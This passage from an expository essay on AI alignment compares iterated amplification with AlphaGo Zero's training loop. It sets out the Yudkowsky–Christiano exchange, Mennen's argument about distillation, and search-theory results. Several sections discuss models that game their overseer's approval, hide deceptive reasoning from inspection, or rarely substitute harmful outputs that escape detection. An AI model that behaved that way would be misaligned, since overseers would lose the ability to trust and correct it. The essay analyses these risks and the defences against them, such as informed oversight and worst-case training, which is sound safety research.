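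Unlike in 2017, AlphaGo Zero was now used to show that developers adopt this kind of loop even without any interest in alignment, which is a good reason to study whether such loops can be made safe. But a definition this wide gives less support to any particular proposal. The DeepMind researcher quoted above listed several proposals that seemed to count as amplification, along with AlphaGo itself, and said it wasn't obvious what didn't count. If nearly every loop of improvement and imitation qualifies, the success of one of them at Go is weak evidence about the rest.

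Recursive reward modelling also blurs Christiano's original contrast between systems that optimize a reward and a system that converges to a fixed point of an improvement operator. DeepMind's agents optimize a reward, although people and their assistants supply it. Christiano and colleagues had moved in the same direction a month earlier. Their experiments used imitation, but they suspected that many important applications would involve learning a reward function from the amplified system and training the model to maximize it. Such a model might find answers that the amplified overseer rates highly but that aren't good, which is a version of the problem that the 2017 argument was meant to avoid.

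Hubinger examined this difference in 2020, when he compared eleven proposals for building safe advanced AI. Five of the eleven have amplification in their names, and the list also includes recursive reward modelling and debate. His definition of amplification keeps the idea of a fixed point but makes no use of Go. The fixed point lets him ask where each version of the training would lead. Pure imitation leads towards HCH, the tree made entirely of people. If the model is instead trained to win the amplified overseer's approval, the limit is a tree in which people alternate with models that are each optimizing for approval. Hubinger thinks it would be quite difficult to guarantee anything about such a tree, because the models might learn to game the approval.

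Hubinger also distinguishes outer alignment from inner alignment. Outer alignment concerns whether people would like a model that really pursued the training objective. Inner alignment concerns whether training produces a model that pursues that objective, rather than one that has picked up a different goal and behaves well for the time being. The 2017 argument dealt mainly with outer alignment, since it required an operator with a good fixed point. For inner alignment, Hubinger suggests having the amplified system inspect the model's internal workings during training. The amplified system is at least as strong as anything the model has learned to imitate, so it has some chance of noticing deception. But he warns that the model could become stronger than its targets, or could hide its reasoning even from a stronger overseer. DeepMind needed no such inspection for AlphaGo Zero, because a network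 that played badly lost its evaluation match.

CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, now teaches iterated amplification in an online textbook as a way to avoid the difficulty of specifying a reward or generating a training signal for complex, fuzzy tasks. Christiano started from the same problem in October 2017.

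## The objection that the game result keeps AlphaGo Zero on target

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), wrote a critique of Christiano's proposal in March 2018. MIRI published it with Christiano's replies between the paragraphs. Responding to the comparison with AlphaGo, Yudkowsky accepts that the program improves by imitating its own search. But he thinks it keeps playing to win because a formula scores it on who won, and iterated amplification has no such formula.

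### Yudkowsky's account of AlphaGo

Yudkowsky describes the loop much as Christiano does. He says that a search guided by the trained network is stronger than the previous search, but weaker than one that actually ran for much longer. He attributes the alignment of the whole system to "the crisp formal loss function at the end of the MCTS".

The loss function is crisp in Go because it contains the game result z, which a short piece of code can compute from the final board without any information about good play. If distillation loses part of what the search found, or the search settles on a bad move, the program loses games that v predicted it would win, and training corrects v. Christiano argued in 2017 that the improvement operator keeps the program on target, while Yudkowsky attributes this to the game result.

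The game result defines what "better" play means and shows whether one way of playing is better than another. Nobody needs to separate these two functions in Go, but in a system that gives advice, one could fail without the other. The system might become more capable while pursuing something nobody wanted, or it might keep the right aim but stop improving.

Christiano agrees that a system built from aligned parts can be unaligned, but he says this results from specific optimization pressures inside the system. He plans to start with weak agents that do no harmful optimization, combine them in a way that adds none, and repeat. If that works, the system doesn't need a score to keep its aims aligned. We would still need some reason to think its answers are getting better, and Yudkowsky's counterexample addresses that point.

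### A Go network that imitates its own longer runs

A recurrent network repeatedly applies the same calculation to an internal state, a list of numbers that serves as its working memory. Yudkowsky imagines one that plays Go and chooses somewhat better moves the longer it runs. His "naive straw version" of capability amplification would train a second network to directly produce the state that the recurrent network reaches after 100 repetitions. The recurrent network would then run for 200 more repetitions from that state, and the second network would learn to produce the later state. The reasoning behind this straw version is that the original network was trying to win at Go, so the result will keep trying to win, and will do it better.

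A little notation shows why this fails. Let s be the board position, f the repeated calculation and hₙ the state after n repetitions, so that

hₙ₊₁ = f(hₙ, s)

The first round of distillation gives a network that outputs h₁₀₀ at once. Another 200 repetitions lead to h₃₀₀, and the next round of distillation gives a network that outputs h₃₀₀ at once. The original network would have reached all of these states by running longer. If the states settle at some h* that f leaves unchanged, training reaches h* faster but cannot get past it. If the move that goes with h* is a blunder, the trained network will play it immediately.

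Yudkowsky stipulates that this network can't get arbitrarily better by running longer, and that no outside loss function measures how well it plays, so it can rely only on "whatever opinion it converges to". He concludes that amplification works only to the extent that the thing being amplified could become very smart if it ran without limit.

MCTS meets that condition. An unlimited search would follow every line of play to a finished game, where the rules determine the score, so it would eventually find perfect play even with a poor network guiding it. AlphaGo Zero's training gives it some of the benefit of that search with a small fraction of the computation. The recurrent network's training also saves computation, but the longer run that it imitates doesn't lead to a good result.

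The counterexample closely resembles "think longer", Christiano's 2017 suggestion that one policy should repeatedly update a shared set of notes. It fits the 2018 version of his idea less well, because in that design a person writes answers throughout training, and that person's judgement comes from outside the model.

### What Christiano's reply assumes

Christiano agrees that amplification can't do better than letting a person think for arbitrarily long. He doesn't consider this a strong objection, because he expects that people "will eventually converge to good enough answers to the questions we face", even if each person has only a short time.

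This assumes that thinking settles down at all. A person might keep changing their mind, or settle on different views depending on which considerations came up first. Yudkowsky allows that his network might similarly diverge into a set of opinions.

The reply also depends on the settled answers being good as well as stable, but more thinking only removes the mistakes a person can notice. A bookkeeper who adds up the same column five times will probably end with the right total, because slips in addition vary between attempts and comparing the totals exposes them. But if the bookkeeper has misread a tax rule, all five calculations contain the same error, and their agreement makes the wrong result look more trustworthy.

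Finding a "good enough" answer is easier than beating a strong opponent at Go, and people may need only answers that get them through the problems in front of them. But somebody has to decide what is good enough, and that can only be another person who has thought for a while. Christiano therefore offers no substitute for the game result and claims that human reasoning can do without one. That is easier to believe about mathematics than about how much the present generation owes to later ones.

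Yudkowsky concedes that the difficulty would be "somewhat alleviated" if the parts of the system were long-lived copies of Christiano. He still doubts whether a trained model could imitate people closely enough, and whether people who each work for a day could build up an understanding that none of them has individually. Both doubts would matter even if hard questions came with a score.

### Where the result enters AlphaGo Zero

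Yudkowsky places the loss function at the end of the MCTS. Taken literally, this is slightly inaccurate for AlphaGo Zero, because most simulations end with the network's own value estimate. Silver and colleagues use the game result as the training target z, as the score for games that finish inside the search, and as the basis for choosing between new and old networks.

Only the value term of the training loss contains the game result z, so z affects p indirectly. Training on z changes v, which changes the averages Q in later searches. Those averages change the visit counts, and p then moves towards the new counts. p can keep giving a bad move high probability for as long as v is wrong about the positions the move leads to, or the search fails to examine the alternatives.

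There is some evidence that v learned more than the program's own habits. AlphaGo Zero had trained on no human games, yet its predictions of the winner in professional games had a mean squared error of 0.177. Always guessing even chances would give 0.25.

To check the program's resignations, DeepMind had it play a tenth of its games to the end, about 490,000 games in the three-day run. This method is a useful precedent for tasks where checking every answer is impractical, but it works only if someone can check a sample exactly.

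Scoring finished games also took care. Silver and colleagues explain that human scoring systems aren't well defined if a game stops before the players have settled the boundaries of their territory. Experienced players don't stop there, but a program that moves at random may. DeepMind therefore used Tromp–Taylor rules, a formal version that gives a score to any board, for self-play and inside the search. It used Chinese rules for tournament and evaluation games. So even in Go, people had to specify a formal objective for training, and it differed slightly from the one used in competition.

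These scores have little direct effect on a search in the opening, because 1,600 simulations don't get close to the end of the game. They matter in the last stages, where the search can use the actual score instead of the network's estimate.

The test against the old network is fairly strict. If the games are treated as independent, two equally strong players would each win about 200 of the 400 games, with a standard deviation of 10. A new network no better than the old one would therefore win more than 55 per cent only about one time in fifty.

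AlphaZero, announced two months after AlphaGo Zero, dropped this test. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert et al., 2017) explains that AlphaZero updates a single network continually and always uses the latest version to generate games. It kept z as the target for v, with a value of 0 for draws, and still scored finished games inside the search. AlphaZero beat the three-day version of AlphaGo Zero by 60 games to 40. It also trained on 21 million games of Go, compared with 4.9 million, and used half as many simulations per move, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of dropping the test. But it does show that the loop can reach the same level without a match between old and new networks.

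MuZero, a later DeepMind program, made even less use of the game result. *Policy Improvement by Planning with Gumbel* (Danihelka, Guez and colleagues, 2022) describes it as learning what amount to the rules of Go, chess and shogi from experience. MuZero searches inside its own learned model of the game, so its search has no exact rules for scoring a finished position. The results of the games it actually plays still come from outside that model. DeepMind's later programs thus dropped two of the three uses of the result but kept training on who won, which supports Yudkowsky's view of what keeps the system on target.

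AlphaGo Zero could probably learn even without z if the search still scored finished games by the rules. If v were trained on the search's own averages instead, accurate values would spread slowly back from the end of the game, as in dynamic programming. Silver, Hubert and colleagues mention an earlier chess program, Meep, that learned by updating its evaluations at every node of its own search. After training by self-play, it beat international masters in 13 of 15 games. Such a program must still use the rules somewhere, and a very small game shows why.

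### A game with four endings

Suppose the first player moves left or right, then the second player moves left or right, and the game ends. The game has seven positions: the start, one after each first move, and four endings. We can label each position a win or a loss for the first player.

A set of labels is consistent if it agrees with good play by both sides. The start is a win for the first player if at least one of the two first moves leads to a win. A position where the second player moves next is a win for the first player only if both replies lead to wins, because otherwise the second player picks the reply that makes the first player lose.

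There are 2⁷ = 128 ways to label seven positions. Once the four endings have labels, consistency determines the other three, so only 2⁴ = 16 labellings are consistent. Consistency rules out the other 112, but it allows every possible labelling of the endings.

The first player can force a win if both endings on the left are wins or both endings on the right are wins. Of the 16 labellings, four have two wins on the left, four have two wins on the right, and one is in both groups, so the first player can force a win in 4 + 4 − 1 = 7 of them.

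Now suppose the rules make the second column of this table true, and a program holds the labels in the third.

| Position | True result | The program's labels |
|---|---|---|
| Ending: left, left | Win | Win |
| Ending: left, right | Loss | Win |
| Ending: right, left | Win | Loss |
| Ending: right, right | Win | Win |
| After left | Loss | Win |
| After right | Win | Loss |
| Start | Win | Win |
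| Move that search recommends | Right | Left |

Both columns are consistent, and the search makes no mistake with either. Given the true results, it recommends right, which wins against any reply. It recommends left when given the program's labels, and a competent opponent then answers with right and wins.

Consistency does not help in choosing the first move. Of the 16 labellings, right is the only winning move in three, left is the only winning move in three, both moves win in one, and both lose in nine. Suppose a program picks one of the 16 at random, searches it perfectly, and tosses a coin when the two moves look equally good. Its chance of playing right is 3/16 + ½ × 10/16 = ½, the same as if it had tossed a coin without searching.

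Training on the search doesn't change this. A network could start with arbitrary labels for all seven positions and train in rounds to match the results of a one-move search. No moves lead out of an ending, so the labels of the endings never change. After one round, the labels of the two middle positions agree with those of the endings, and after the next, the label of the start does too. The network has then reached a fixed point. Its play has improved by its own values, but whether it has improved at the real game depends on the arbitrary labels of the four endings.

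The rules solve the problem by supplying those four labels. Each true label halves the number of consistent labellings that remain, from 16 to 8, then 4, 2 and 1. Three correct labels may not be enough. In the game above, a single wrong label does no harm if it is on "left, left", but on any other ending it makes the two first moves look equally good, and the program again has to choose between them at random.

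This supports Yudkowsky's claim that something outside the loop has to determine which answers are right at the bottom. But the true labels of the endings are enough, without a score for the final answer, if the program also has the right way of combining them.

### The questions a person answers alone

In iterated amplification, the questions that H, the person in charge, answers without help correspond to the endings in Go. H also decides how to combine subanswers, whereas in Go the rules and the players' opposing interests determine this. If every question eventually breaks down into ones that H can answer alone, then H's unaided answers and ways of combining answers determine all the others. The loop therefore has an anchor, unlike Yudkowsky's recurrent network.

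But the anchor is H's judgement, and H can be wrong. Suppose H wrongly believes that two common medicines are safe to take together. H uses this belief to answer questions about single prescriptions, then about treatment plans for patients with several illnesses, and later about which drugs a hospital should stock. Each answer agrees with the earlier answers it builds on, so nothing in the loop exposes the mistake. If a Go program mislabelled an ending, playing the game would soon reveal the error.

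How serious this is depends on what the anchor is for. If the goal is a system that tries to do what its overseer wants, H's judgement about what matters is the right anchor, and no outside score could replace it, but if the goal is true answers about medicines, H's judgement is only a stand-in for the truth. The missing game result is therefore a stronger objection to the claim that amplified systems will become highly capable than to the claim that they will keep their overseer's aims. Yudkowsky put it roughly the other way round, describing the loss function as the source of alignment.

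Readers of *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* discussed the same issue when Christiano's post appeared on LessWrong in January 2019. Charlie Steiner said that the eventual win keeps p tied to reality. He contrasted tree search with training a model A to predict a person who consults A, which seemed to him to be a search for an answer that reproduces itself, with no guarantee that one exists or is a good idea.

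Christiano agreed that AlphaGo Zero is in a real sense "better-grounded" than iterated amplification in general, and more likely to be stable. He said this partly motivated the 2018 experiments, which used puzzles whose basic questions have exact answers. Steiner then realised that the tree was meant to be a tree of tasks broken into smaller tasks, and said this made the analogy "a lot tighter".

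Another commenter, Gurkenglas, asked whether A is also grounded, since at some point the person has no A left to consult. Steiner agreed that it is when training data is being collected. But he still saw a difference during amplification, because a simulated game of Go has a winner even if both sides play badly or at random, and A has no signal like that.

Steiner's description fits the rollouts of older programs better than it fits AlphaGo Zero's search. It also applies to AlphaGo Zero's complete games against itself, and it matters most when training begins. The program's first games are close to random, but each one played to the end still has a correct score. In the game with four endings, an opponent who replies at random loses half the time after left and every time after right, so even random play gives better results for the better move. Random play can mislead in bigger games, where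 a move may beat nine replies out of ten and lose to the tenth. As the players improve, they find the tenth reply, and the results correct the estimate.

A bad decomposition is much less informative than a failed attempt at Go. If H splits a question about a treatment plan into unrelated subquestions, accurate answers to them reveal very little about the plan and don't show that the split was bad. AlphaGo Zero could start from random parameters because it learned something true about the game from failed attempts. Iterated amplification lacks this feedback, so each step up to harder questions has to be small enough that H's ways of splitting them still work.

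### When search improves a policy

A search can examine every line of play in a game with four endings, but only a tiny fraction of them in Go, so it isn't obvious that the move it recommends there is better than the network's first guess. The measured difference is large, however. AlphaGo Zero's network had an Elo rating of 3,055 when it played its most probable move without searching, and 5,185 with five seconds of search per move.

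Danihelka and colleagues state exactly what an improvement requires. Let π(a) be the network's probability for move a, in their notation, and q(a) the value of that move. A search improves the policy if the move it finally selects has an expected value at least as high as the policy's own average:

E[q(selected move)] ≥ Σ π(a) q(a)

They also show how a sensible-looking search can fail this test. Suppose three moves have values of 0, 0 and 1, and the network gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Choosing a move at random with those probabilities has an expected value of 0.2. A search with time to examine only two moves looks at the two most probable and plays one of them, which has a value of 0, so the search makes the policy worse.

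Danihelka and colleagues point out that the random noise AlphaZero adds to its priors doesn't guarantee an improvement either. The problem arises when AlphaZero runs few simulations relative to the number of moves. They say it works well with many simulations.

Grill and colleagues had explained why in *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization* (2020). They showed that AlphaZero's visit counts approximate the solution of a problem that nobody had set out to solve. Among all possible policies y, the solution is the one that maximizes

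Σ Q(a) y(a) − λ · KL(p, y)

The first term is the average value of the moves under y, where Q gives each move's average value in the search. KL(p, y) measures how far y is from the network's policy p, and is zero when the two are equal. The weight λ is c√N / (|A| + N), where N is the number of simulations, |A| is the number of moves and c is the exploration constant. As the search gets longer, λ shrinks, so the solution depends less on p and more on Q.

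The exact solution's average Q is never lower than p's. Choosing y = p incurs no penalty, so it scores Σ Q(a) p(a). The best y must score at least that much after its penalty is subtracted, and the penalty can't be negative, so its average Q must be at least as high.

The earlier three-move example of AlphaGo Zero's search shows the size of the effect. The moves had priors of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and average values Q of 0.21, 0.30 and 0.27, so the network's policy has an average Q of 0.249. For 100 simulations, the exact solution gives the moves probabilities of about 0.32, 0.47 and 0.21, with an average Q of 0.265. For 1,600 simulations, the probabilities are 0.125, 0.75 and 0.125, the same as the shares of visits in the example, and the average Q is 0.285. Always playing the best move would give 0.30.

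Real visit counts only approach this solution. If the solution stays fixed during the search, Grill and colleagues prove that no move's share of visits differs from it by more than (|A| − 1) / (|A| + N). With the 362 moves of Go, that limit is 0.18 for 1,600 simulations and 0.96 for 16, which is practically no limit. When the search finds a very good new line late, the visit counts may take many more simulations to reflect it. Moves the search never tries get no benefit from it. Grill and colleagues therefore replaced the visit counts with the exact solution. Their version performed consistently well across search budgets, whereas the original's performance depended heavily on the budget.

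Danihelka and colleagues found a way to guarantee improvement even with two simulations. For each move, their program draws a random number from a Gumbel distribution and adds it to the logarithm of the move's probability. It then examines the moves with the highest totals, which is equivalent to drawing different moves at random according to the network's policy. To each examined move's total, the program adds a term that increases with the move's value, and it plays the move with the highest new total. Without that term, the choice would be an ordinary random draw from the policy. Adding the term can only switch the choice to a move of equal or higher value.

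In the counterexample, when the program draws two different moves, the good one is among them about 49 per cent of the time. If the program gives enough weight to value, its expected value is about 0.49, compared with 0.2 for the policy and 0 for the search that failed. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls such a provable improvement unusual among variants of MCTS, which people often use mainly as heuristics.

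The guarantee holds when the search evaluates the moves correctly, and this condition bears directly on Yudkowsky's objection. The mathematics works for any values. *Self-Improvement for Neural Combinatorial Optimization* (2024) restates the central lemma for an arbitrary function q, which assigns a number to each option. If q is the true chance of winning, the new policy wins more often, but if q comes from a program that mislabels the results of games, the same proof shows that the new policy is better at getting what the program wrongly counts as wins. Search theory therefore explains how amplification can make progress towards a standard, but it doesn't explain where the standard comes from.

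For a person coordinating copies of a model, the inequality would look the same, with q(a) as the quality of answer a, but nobody can compute q. As in the failure with two simulations, if H asks only the most obvious subquestions, H may never ask the one that would have changed the answer. Occasionally asking an unlikely subquestion would help, as trying unlikely moves does in Go, but only if H can recognise a good reply.

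## Whether imitation loses more than search restores

AlphaGo Zero's network never copied its search perfectly, so each round of training lost part of what the search had found, but the program still improved. In *A comment on the IDA-AlphaGoZero metaphor; capabilities versus alignment* (Alignment Forum, July 2018), Alex Mennen applied this pattern to alignment. He argued that it is acceptable for distillation to damage a system's alignment a little, provided the next round of amplification repairs the damage.

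### Skilled play towards the wrong end

Mennen separates a Go program's alignment from its capability. A program that is clearly trying to win and still loses to moderately skilled opponents is aligned but weak. Another program might be misaligned but very good at steering games towards positions that have nothing to do with winning. Mennen suggests building one by adding a tree search to a value network that rates positions more or less arbitrarily. The search will find clever routes to highly rated positions, even if those positions are lost.

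AlphaGo Zero has a mild form of this fault whenever its network overrates a bad position, because the search then steers toward it. But the search also evaluates the positions that follow, and if their values are lower, the average for the overrated position falls. Mennen concludes that search improves the program's capability and alignment, while training the network to approximate the search reduces both. Since AlphaGo Zero worked, the search must have added more than the imitation took away. In iterated amplification, the extra computation would add capability and the human overseer would add alignment.

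We can write his comparison as a formula. Let xₙ be the network's playing strength after round n, G the search's lead over that network, and L the amount by which the next network falls short of the search it copies. Then

xₙ₊₁ = xₙ + G − L

The network improves as long as G is greater than L. Suppose the search is 400 Elo points stronger than the network, and the next network captures only a tenth of that lead. L is then 360, but the network has still gained 40 points, and the next search starts from a stronger network. Anthony and colleagues say that the same two quantities control how fast expert iteration learns. Once the network stops improving, G equals L, so each round of imitation loses the whole lead that search provides, and each new search restores it.

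Comparing totals works for playing strength, but Mennen's conclusion is about particular errors. He says distillation must not cause alignment problems that the next amplification will fail to correct. Let e be the amount of one kind of error in the network. Suppose each round removes a fraction r of it and imitation adds a fresh amount d:

eₙ₊₁ = (1 − r)eₙ + d

The error settles at d/r, where d is the error added each round and r is the fraction of the error removed. If d is 1, the error settles at 2 when r is a half and at 10 when r is a tenth. If r is zero, it grows by 1 every round. A system could therefore gain strength for a long time while an uncorrected error accumulates.

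In Go, r is above zero for mistaken values because later positions eventually lead to finished games, which the rules score. Mennen doesn't mention the game result. He says only that search corrects a position's value by comparing it with the values of later positions, but those values can all agree and still be wrong, as in the game with four endings. Without scored endings, searching with his arbitrary value network would remove the inconsistencies but leave the other errors. He also attributes the correction to search and the loss to retraining, although retraining also moves v towards the real results.

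In iterated amplification, the person in charge would have to correct the errors. If that person can't recognise an error, r is zero for that error, and Mennen's argument gives no reassurance.

### How much of the search a network keeps

After 40 days of training, AlphaGo Zero's network alone was rated at 3,055 Elo, while the full program, which adds search, was rated at 5,185. Taken literally, the 2,130-point gap means that the network alone would win about one game in 200,000 against the full program. No one could check that figure directly, but search clearly still adds a great deal of strength.

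The network still learned a lot, coming within 90 points of AlphaGo Fan without looking ahead. AlphaGo Fan, which searched using 176 graphics processors, was rated 3,144 in the same tournament. The 2,130-point gap overstates the loss per round, because a network that learns from short searches can't be expected to match a long one. Silver and colleagues allowed only 0.4 seconds a move in the evaluation games that tracked the program's progress.

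A recent chess program shows how the gap depends on search length. Braun (2026), in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, trained a small network, starting from random play, in two and a half days on one machine with eight graphics processors. He then tested it against Stockfish 13, a conventional chess engine, limiting the number of positions Stockfish could examine.

| Searches per move | Elo rating |
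|---|---|
| None | 1,658 |
| 100 | 2,456 |
| 1,000 | 2,925 |
| 10,000 | 3,114 |
| 100,000 | 3,251 |

During training, the network learned from searches of 300 to 800 simulations, yet without search it is about 800 rating points weaker than with a search of just 100 simulations. *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* (2026) reports a similar gap in a digital card game, where one network playing against a champion program won 51.35 per cent of its games with search and 26.8 per cent without it.

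In Hex, by contrast, a network that Anthony and colleagues trained to copy a plain tree search played about as well as the search itself. It won 87 of their 162 games, or 54 per cent, with a margin of error of about 8 points either way. In an earlier experiment on Atari games, a network trained on 800,000 moves from a tree search still fell well short of that search.

Besides the 50 Elo points from imitating visit counts, Anthony and colleagues gained 120 by training on positions from the network's own games. They collected 300,000 of these positions and ran the search on each to produce a training target. A network that makes small mistakes soon reaches positions that the search would have avoided, and a training set made only from the search's games contains few examples of how to recover.

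The next search, guided by this network, won 97 per cent of games against the plain search, a lead of about 600 Elo points. Doubling the plain search gave a win rate of only 56 per cent, a lead of 42 points. The network alone was about as strong as the plain search, so L was close to zero in this round, G was about 600, and Mennen's inequality held easily. But the teacher in this first round was a fairly weak search that evaluated positions by playing random moves to the end of the game.

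The search's lead over the network shrinks as training goes on. In *Policy Gradient Search*, Anthony, Nishihara and colleagues (2019) trained a later Hex program for 450 epochs, or stages of training, and compared its network with a tree search of 800 simulations a move. The search was 481 points stronger after 10 epochs, 244 after 230 and 171 at the end. Each tournament had its own scale, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but the fall is much larger than the measurement error of about 30 points. As the search adds less, the network has to imitate it more accurately to keep improving.

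Search may also add more in a harder game. The same researchers trained their version of AlphaZero on two board sizes. At the end of training, search added 123 points on the 9 by 9 board and 269 on the 13 by 13 board, again on separate scales.

How much a network can absorb also depends on its design. *Chessformer* (2026) describes a chess network that learned from games by Leela Chess Zero, an open-source recreation of AlphaZero. It is rated 2,374 when it chooses a move in one pass, and 2,466 when it evaluates the position after every legal move and picks the best. An older network of about the same size but a different design is rated 2,096 in one pass. Ratings like these need careful interpretation because they can vary with the opponents. Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026) point out in *Beyond Search-Imitation* that another chess network was rated 2,895 against people playing fast games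 online and 2,299 against other programs.

### Which errors the next search repairs

Search can play far better than the network alone without removing the errors of imitation. Silver and colleagues trained four networks of different designs on the same 2 million self-play games, then gave each one AlphaGo Zero's search with 5 seconds a move. A newer type of network added over 600 Elo points, and combining the policy and the value estimate in one network added about 600 more, though some of the second gain came from faster computation. The networks that learned less from the games remained far weaker, even with the same search.

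Braun tested this more directly by training small student networks to imitate larger ones. One student was 176 points weaker than its teacher when both used 25 searches a move, and 258 points weaker when both used 250. Braun concludes that deeper search increased the teacher's advantage instead of making up for the student's errors. He warns that the teacher and the training data had known flaws, so the exact gaps may not apply elsewhere.

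Giving only the student more search can make up the difference, but it takes more time per move. Another of Braun's students, with a thirteenth of its teacher's parameters, trailed by 291 points when both used 64 searches. It caught up only when it used 850 searches to the teacher's 64. The student could do 186 searches in the time the teacher needed for 64, so matching the teacher took it about four and a half times as long per move.

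This evidence counts against the idea that search restores what imitation loses, but not against Mennen's inequality. The inequality requires only that a student with search be better than its teacher without search, not that the two be equal when both search the same amount. In Braun's main training run, the first 100 searches added about 800 points, much more than either student's deficit.

Some imitation errors follow a pattern. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) examined one of Leela's networks as it solved chess puzzles. The network has 15 layers, and the researchers worked out which move it would have chosen if it had stopped after each one. In thousands of puzzles, the winning move ranked first at some middle layer, but a quieter, safer move later replaced it. Of these puzzles, 57 per cent required a sacrifice, compared with 26 per cent of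 the puzzles the network solved.

Safe moves are usually good, and the network seems to have learned that too broadly. The error comes from the imitation, since the search results it was meant to copy would have put almost all their weight on the winning move. An error like this doesn't average out over many positions, because it is always in the same direction.

But Leela's search has a good chance of correcting it. In 97 per cent of these puzzles, the network's value estimate was higher after the winning move than after the move it chose, so a search that looked one move ahead and compared the two would choose the winning move. The value estimate can correct the policy because it was learned from the results of games, and so contains information that the policy lost. This is good evidence for Mennen's account of Go. It also suggests that iterated amplification would need a second source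 of judgement that doesn't share the model's mistakes.

The search also has to try the right move. In the earlier example of a 1,600-simulation search, the moves under consideration ended with scores of about 0.31. An unvisited move has a Q of zero and a bonus of √1,600, or 40, times its prior, so its prior must be at least 0.8 per cent for the search to try it even once. If imitation lowers a brilliant move's prior below that level, the search will miss the move unless the random noise at the root raises its prior.

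Miłosz and colleagues found a similar limit when they tried to repair the errors with more training. They trained the *Chessformer* network further on games against itself, without search, rewarding it for winning. After about 2,000 steps it solved 94.9 per cent of 100,000 puzzles, up from 93.9 per cent, and its playing strength was about the same or slightly higher. In the newly solved puzzles, the original network had ranked the winning move second or third. The training recovered none of the solutions to which the original network had given a probability below about 5 per cent.

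So the loop can repair an error if it still considers the better option and an independent signal shows that the option is better. A person directing copies of a model could easily lack both. If no copy ever mentions an option, the person may not think of it, and there is no game result to show what they missed. Errors could also spread from one subanswer to the next within a single tree of questions.

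### Nearly exact imitation

Blundering in one position out of a million barely lowers a Go program's rating, but for a powerful AI system, one action in a million might be enough to do permanent harm. Yudkowsky raised this problem in his exchange with Christiano, which MIRI published.

Yudkowsky thinks the most interesting idea in Christiano's proposal is that a model might imitate people exactly. An exact copy of a trustworthy person is as trustworthy as the person, while a system that learned to maximize the person's approval may not be. But exact imitation would be extremely hard. Yudkowsky compares it to building a program that plays so much like Shusaku, a nineteenth-century Go master, that a scholar couldn't tell the difference, which is harder than building one that beats him. He therefore wants to know how quickly the guarantee of trustworthiness weakens as the copy becomes less exact.

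The guarantee protects against a difficulty Yudkowsky calls "X-and-only-X". If a developer asks an AI system for a program that solves Rubik's cubes, the developer can easily test whether the program solves them and how many moves it takes. Testing that the program does nothing else is much harder. Yudkowsky imagines a program that also manipulates the computer's memory to send out mobile phone signals. Training on the test rewards X, solving the cube, but the developer wants a program optimized only for X. A person asked to write a cube solver would not make it send phone signals, and neither would an exact copy of that person.

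An inexact copy might or might not. Yudkowsky says it depends on what "nearly exact" means:

- If the copy behaves just like Christiano but is 5 IQ points less intelligent, the guarantee survives fairly well.
- If the copy's outputs are numerically close to the original's, a clever adversary could do a lot of damage with small changes, and the guarantee disappears quickly.
- If people can't tell the copy from a human in conversation, there is no protection against any harm that people can't detect.

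Ordinary training measures something like the numerical closeness between a model's outputs and the ones it imitates. Suppose a model copies a person perfectly, except that it has a one-in-a-million chance of sending a harmful message instead. Its average cross-entropy loss would be about 0.000001 higher than a perfect copy's, which no developer would notice.

Yudkowsky estimates how much work it would take to detect a model that occasionally substitutes a harmful message for a human one. He imagines a huge organisation of simulated people who exchange a quadrillion messages, of which a billion offer an opening for an attack. If each of these has a one-in-a-million chance of being a harmful substitute, about a thousand will be. Developers could compare the model's predictions with what real people write, but each comparison shifts the odds by only one part in a million, so reaching odds of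 1,000 to 1 takes about 7 million comparisons. He doubles this to 14 million because, among a million candidate models, some dishonest ones would pass by luck. Each comparison requires a person to think for a day, so the total is about 38,000 years of work.

Christiano's best guess is that, given plausible assumptions, a small, fixed number of samples for each bad model would be enough. He calls this a tricky mathematical problem, but not a very frightening one compared with the others. He had in any case become pessimistic about training many models and weeding out the bad ones, the method Yudkowsky had in mind.

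Go programs are a mild example of the gap between average and worst-case performance. Superhuman programs still lose to some unusual styles of play that rarely come up in their training games, even though they search before every move.

### Informed oversight and worst-case training

Christiano agrees with much of this. He doesn't expect perfect imitation to be possible, and says his proposal never relied on it to solve the X-and-only-X problem. He would use two other methods.

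In informed oversight, a smarter agent supervises the model and can partly see how the model reached its answer. The overseer might, for example, share parameters with the model and learn to explain the model's reasoning. A person who tests the cube-solving program sees only that it solves cubes, but an informed overseer might also learn that one block of code has nothing to do with cubes and ask what it is for. The overseer would be an amplified version of an earlier model, so it has to be more capable than the model it supervises and already trustworthy.

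The other method is worst-case training, which aims to make a model behave acceptably even on the inputs where it does worst. In adversarial training, someone searches for situations where the model behaves badly and trains it on them. Developers can also try to prove that certain failures are impossible (verification) or understand the model's internal workings well enough to see why it would not fail (transparency).

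With these in place, Christiano would accept very poor imitations. He expects them to "mess up all over the place", but without pursuing some harmful goal. Amplification would then have to make up for the lost skill. This is stricter than Mennen's condition, which allows distillation to introduce alignment errors if the next round removes them. Christiano wants to keep such errors out of the model altogether. His version is safer if he can achieve it, because nobody then has to recognise them later.

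The chess results offer some support for looking inside a network. When Sandmann and colleagues adjusted the network's internal calculations to weaken its preference for safe moves, it solved 71.7 per cent of the puzzles whose solutions it had found and then dropped. They had repaired an imitation error by finding its cause. However, the puzzles had known solutions, and an overseer would often have to recognise a suppressed answer as correct without a solution to compare it with.

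Training on failures can also do harm. Miłosz and colleagues trained one version of their network only on puzzles. It improved the most at solving them but lost roughly 260 Elo points in actual play. A developer who fixes one set of failures needs to check that the model hasn't become worse at other tasks, which is much harder to measure outside games.

Yudkowsky's deeper objection is that an AI system able to imitate people well enough, even when thousands of copies work together in strange arrangements, would itself be very powerful. He suspects that developers would therefore need an aligned superintelligence before they could begin. Christiano thinks weak and unreliable imitations would be enough to start with, because being less intelligent wouldn't make them malicious. He also says he would be "largely convinced that I'm doomed" if someone convinced him that either informed oversight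 or reliable worst-case behaviour was impossible.

### The cost of making distillation safe

In the comments on *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification*, two readers, Ofer and Wei Dai, discussed whether safe distillation could stay competitive. Ofer thought making distillation safe was the hardest part of the proposal. After another reader pointed to worst-case training, Ofer doubted that a system built that way could keep up with competitors without such restrictions.

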